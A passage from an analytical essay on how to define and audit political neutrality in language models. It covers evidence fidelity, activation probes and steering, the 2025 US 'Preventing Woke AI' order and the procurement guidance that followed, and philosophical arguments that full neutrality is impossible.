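Negative numbers mean left-wing on the first scale and libertarian on the second. DeepSeek R1's default position is much closer to neutral than Gemini's, but R1 is one of the least neutral models in the study when neutrality is measured by how readily a model argues for different positions. Most models had trouble with authoritarian positions and with positions that combine right-wing economics and social liberalism.

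A model can have a small window for reasons other than political restriction. It will also stay near the centre if it ignores its assigned character or writes essays that the judge can't classify. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, though it agreed with human ratings on about 90% of a sample when the categories were reduced to two. Researchers should repeat the test on current models, ideally checking whether each essay fits its character.

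To examine the range of views inside a model, an auditor could ask it a neutral question and compare how strongly the sparse autoencoder features for each side's main arguments activate before it starts to answer. If only one side's features activate, the answer will probably be one-sided. If both sides' features activate but the answer covers only one side, the selection happens in later layers.

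### Following the evidence

Parties sometimes disagree about facts, and a model that takes the midpoint between them on those questions will be wrong. Fidelity to evidence therefore has the strongest case as the definition of neutrality for a tool that people use to look things up.

Suppose the parties dispute ten factual claims, and the evidence supports the Democrats on seven and the Republicans on three. An accurate model agrees with the Democrats on seven claims. A model that agrees with each party on five must get at least two wrong. A different selection of ten claims could make the same accurate model look right-wing. An auditor therefore shouldn't include factual disputes in a measure of lean without separately scoring the model's accuracy on them.

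Cases with mixed evidence are harder. Economists' estimates of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate vary widely, and a model can be accurate in every sentence while citing only the estimates that support one side. Evidence also can't determine whether higher pay is worth a given loss of jobs.

Inside a model, fidelity to evidence would mean that factual answers don't depend on the political direction. An auditor could test this by asking how many workers a minimum wage law would affect, pushing the model left and right along that direction, and checking whether the number changes.

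### What the US government requires of the models it buys

The US government combines evidence and neutrality in a single standard. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

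The order's one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It names no dogma from the right. A model that presents systemic racism as a disputed idea with serious arguments on both sides would be neutral by Rawls's standard, but an agency could read the order as excluding that model.

The ban covers only partisan judgments that developers build in "intentionally", so a lean that a model picks up from web text by accident doesn't break it, although it might still conflict with the broader requirement to be neutral. An activation probe can't determine whether a lean was intentional, because it only shows what the model represents.

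The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and requires agencies to obtain a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report violations. For more sensitive uses, agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics but sets no passing score. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their rules, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

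Both documents tell agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The government will therefore judge neutrality almost entirely from text and paperwork, unless a developer volunteers internal measurements.

*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors test themselves and for requiring changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. This is overstated, because probes can separate true from false statements in a model's activations, at least on uncontroversial subjects. The criticism of self-testing is stronger, because vendors can choose the definition of bias under which their own model scores best.

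Two large federal buyers changed their rules in October 2026, in different directions. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had drafted a contract clause based on the order's principles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops most of that wording, including the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

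The clause took effect on October 19. A day later, the Pentagon issued guidance that keeps the order's principles and adds template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A developer that sells to both buyers must now work with two descriptions of neutrality.

Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI is "unworkable" and that companies will change their models' output to suit "the political requirements of the moment". A published test with a stated reference point would at least make such changes visible.

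### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible, for several reasons. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject. The centre of the political spectrum is itself a position, so moving a model there replaces one stance with another. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Finally, the people who produce the training data have their own views, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some biased answers.

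They still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information instead, presenting reasonable views, and labelling bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, reflecting each user's views, and publishing the system's biases. The last applies to the whole market, where models with different slants could balance each other, as newspapers do.

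The centre is also a position, so no zero would be accepted by every political view. An auditor can still measure distance from a stated zero, just as a thermometer works although Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places. Tolerance is also a value that not everyone shares, but Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who do.

Their argument about verification allows for internal measures. An auditor who can't observe a developer's intentions or an answer's long-term consequences may still be able to show that a political direction in the model's representations changes what it writes. This would be evidence about how the model produces its answers, though it wouldn't establish neutrality.

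People can also agree that an answer is slanted without agreeing on a philosophy. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral increased the number of users who trusted them. Agreement across parties is a practical standard, but it depends on what users notice, so an answer that leaves out an unfamiliar argument may seem fair to everyone.

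Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries. Such a label suits the evidence better than a single neutrality score. It could show that a model is 0.1 to the right of the median American voter, 0.1 to the left of the midpoint between the parties, and equally helpful with 94% of mirrored requests.

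### Is a model neutral if it never acts on what it represents?

A model may represent partisanship in detail in its activations and still write balanced text. Such a model has no lean if lean means the distance between a model's default stance and a reference point.

A model needs much of this political information to be fair. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, which requires telling the sides apart. A model also has to represent "death tax" as a partisan name for the estate tax before it can avoid the phrase. Tam's and Kabir's experiments suggest that removing political information may also make a model more partisan or more likely to refuse.

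However, structure that a model doesn't currently use may affect its answers later. Steering reversed some of the stances of Tam's instruct model, and a little training on economics shifted GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated subjects. A company could accidentally introduce a lean while training a model for customer service, and an audit of the original model's text would not have revealed the risk.

How much the possibility of reactivation matters depends on who can change the model. Anyone can retrain a model with published weights, while users of a closed chatbot can usually influence it only through their prompts. But that possibility alone can't count as a lean, because every model that knows enough about politics to be useful could be pushed in either direction.

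A difference in how easily a model moves left and right would be more informative. Suppose a model is balanced by default, but a push of 2 units to the left makes half of its answers partisan, while a push to the right takes 5 units to do the same. A small disturbance is then more likely to move the model left. An auditor could report this difference separately from the model's lean, as a measure of how stable its balance is on each side. In the economics experiment, GPT-4.1 was about equally easy to move either way.
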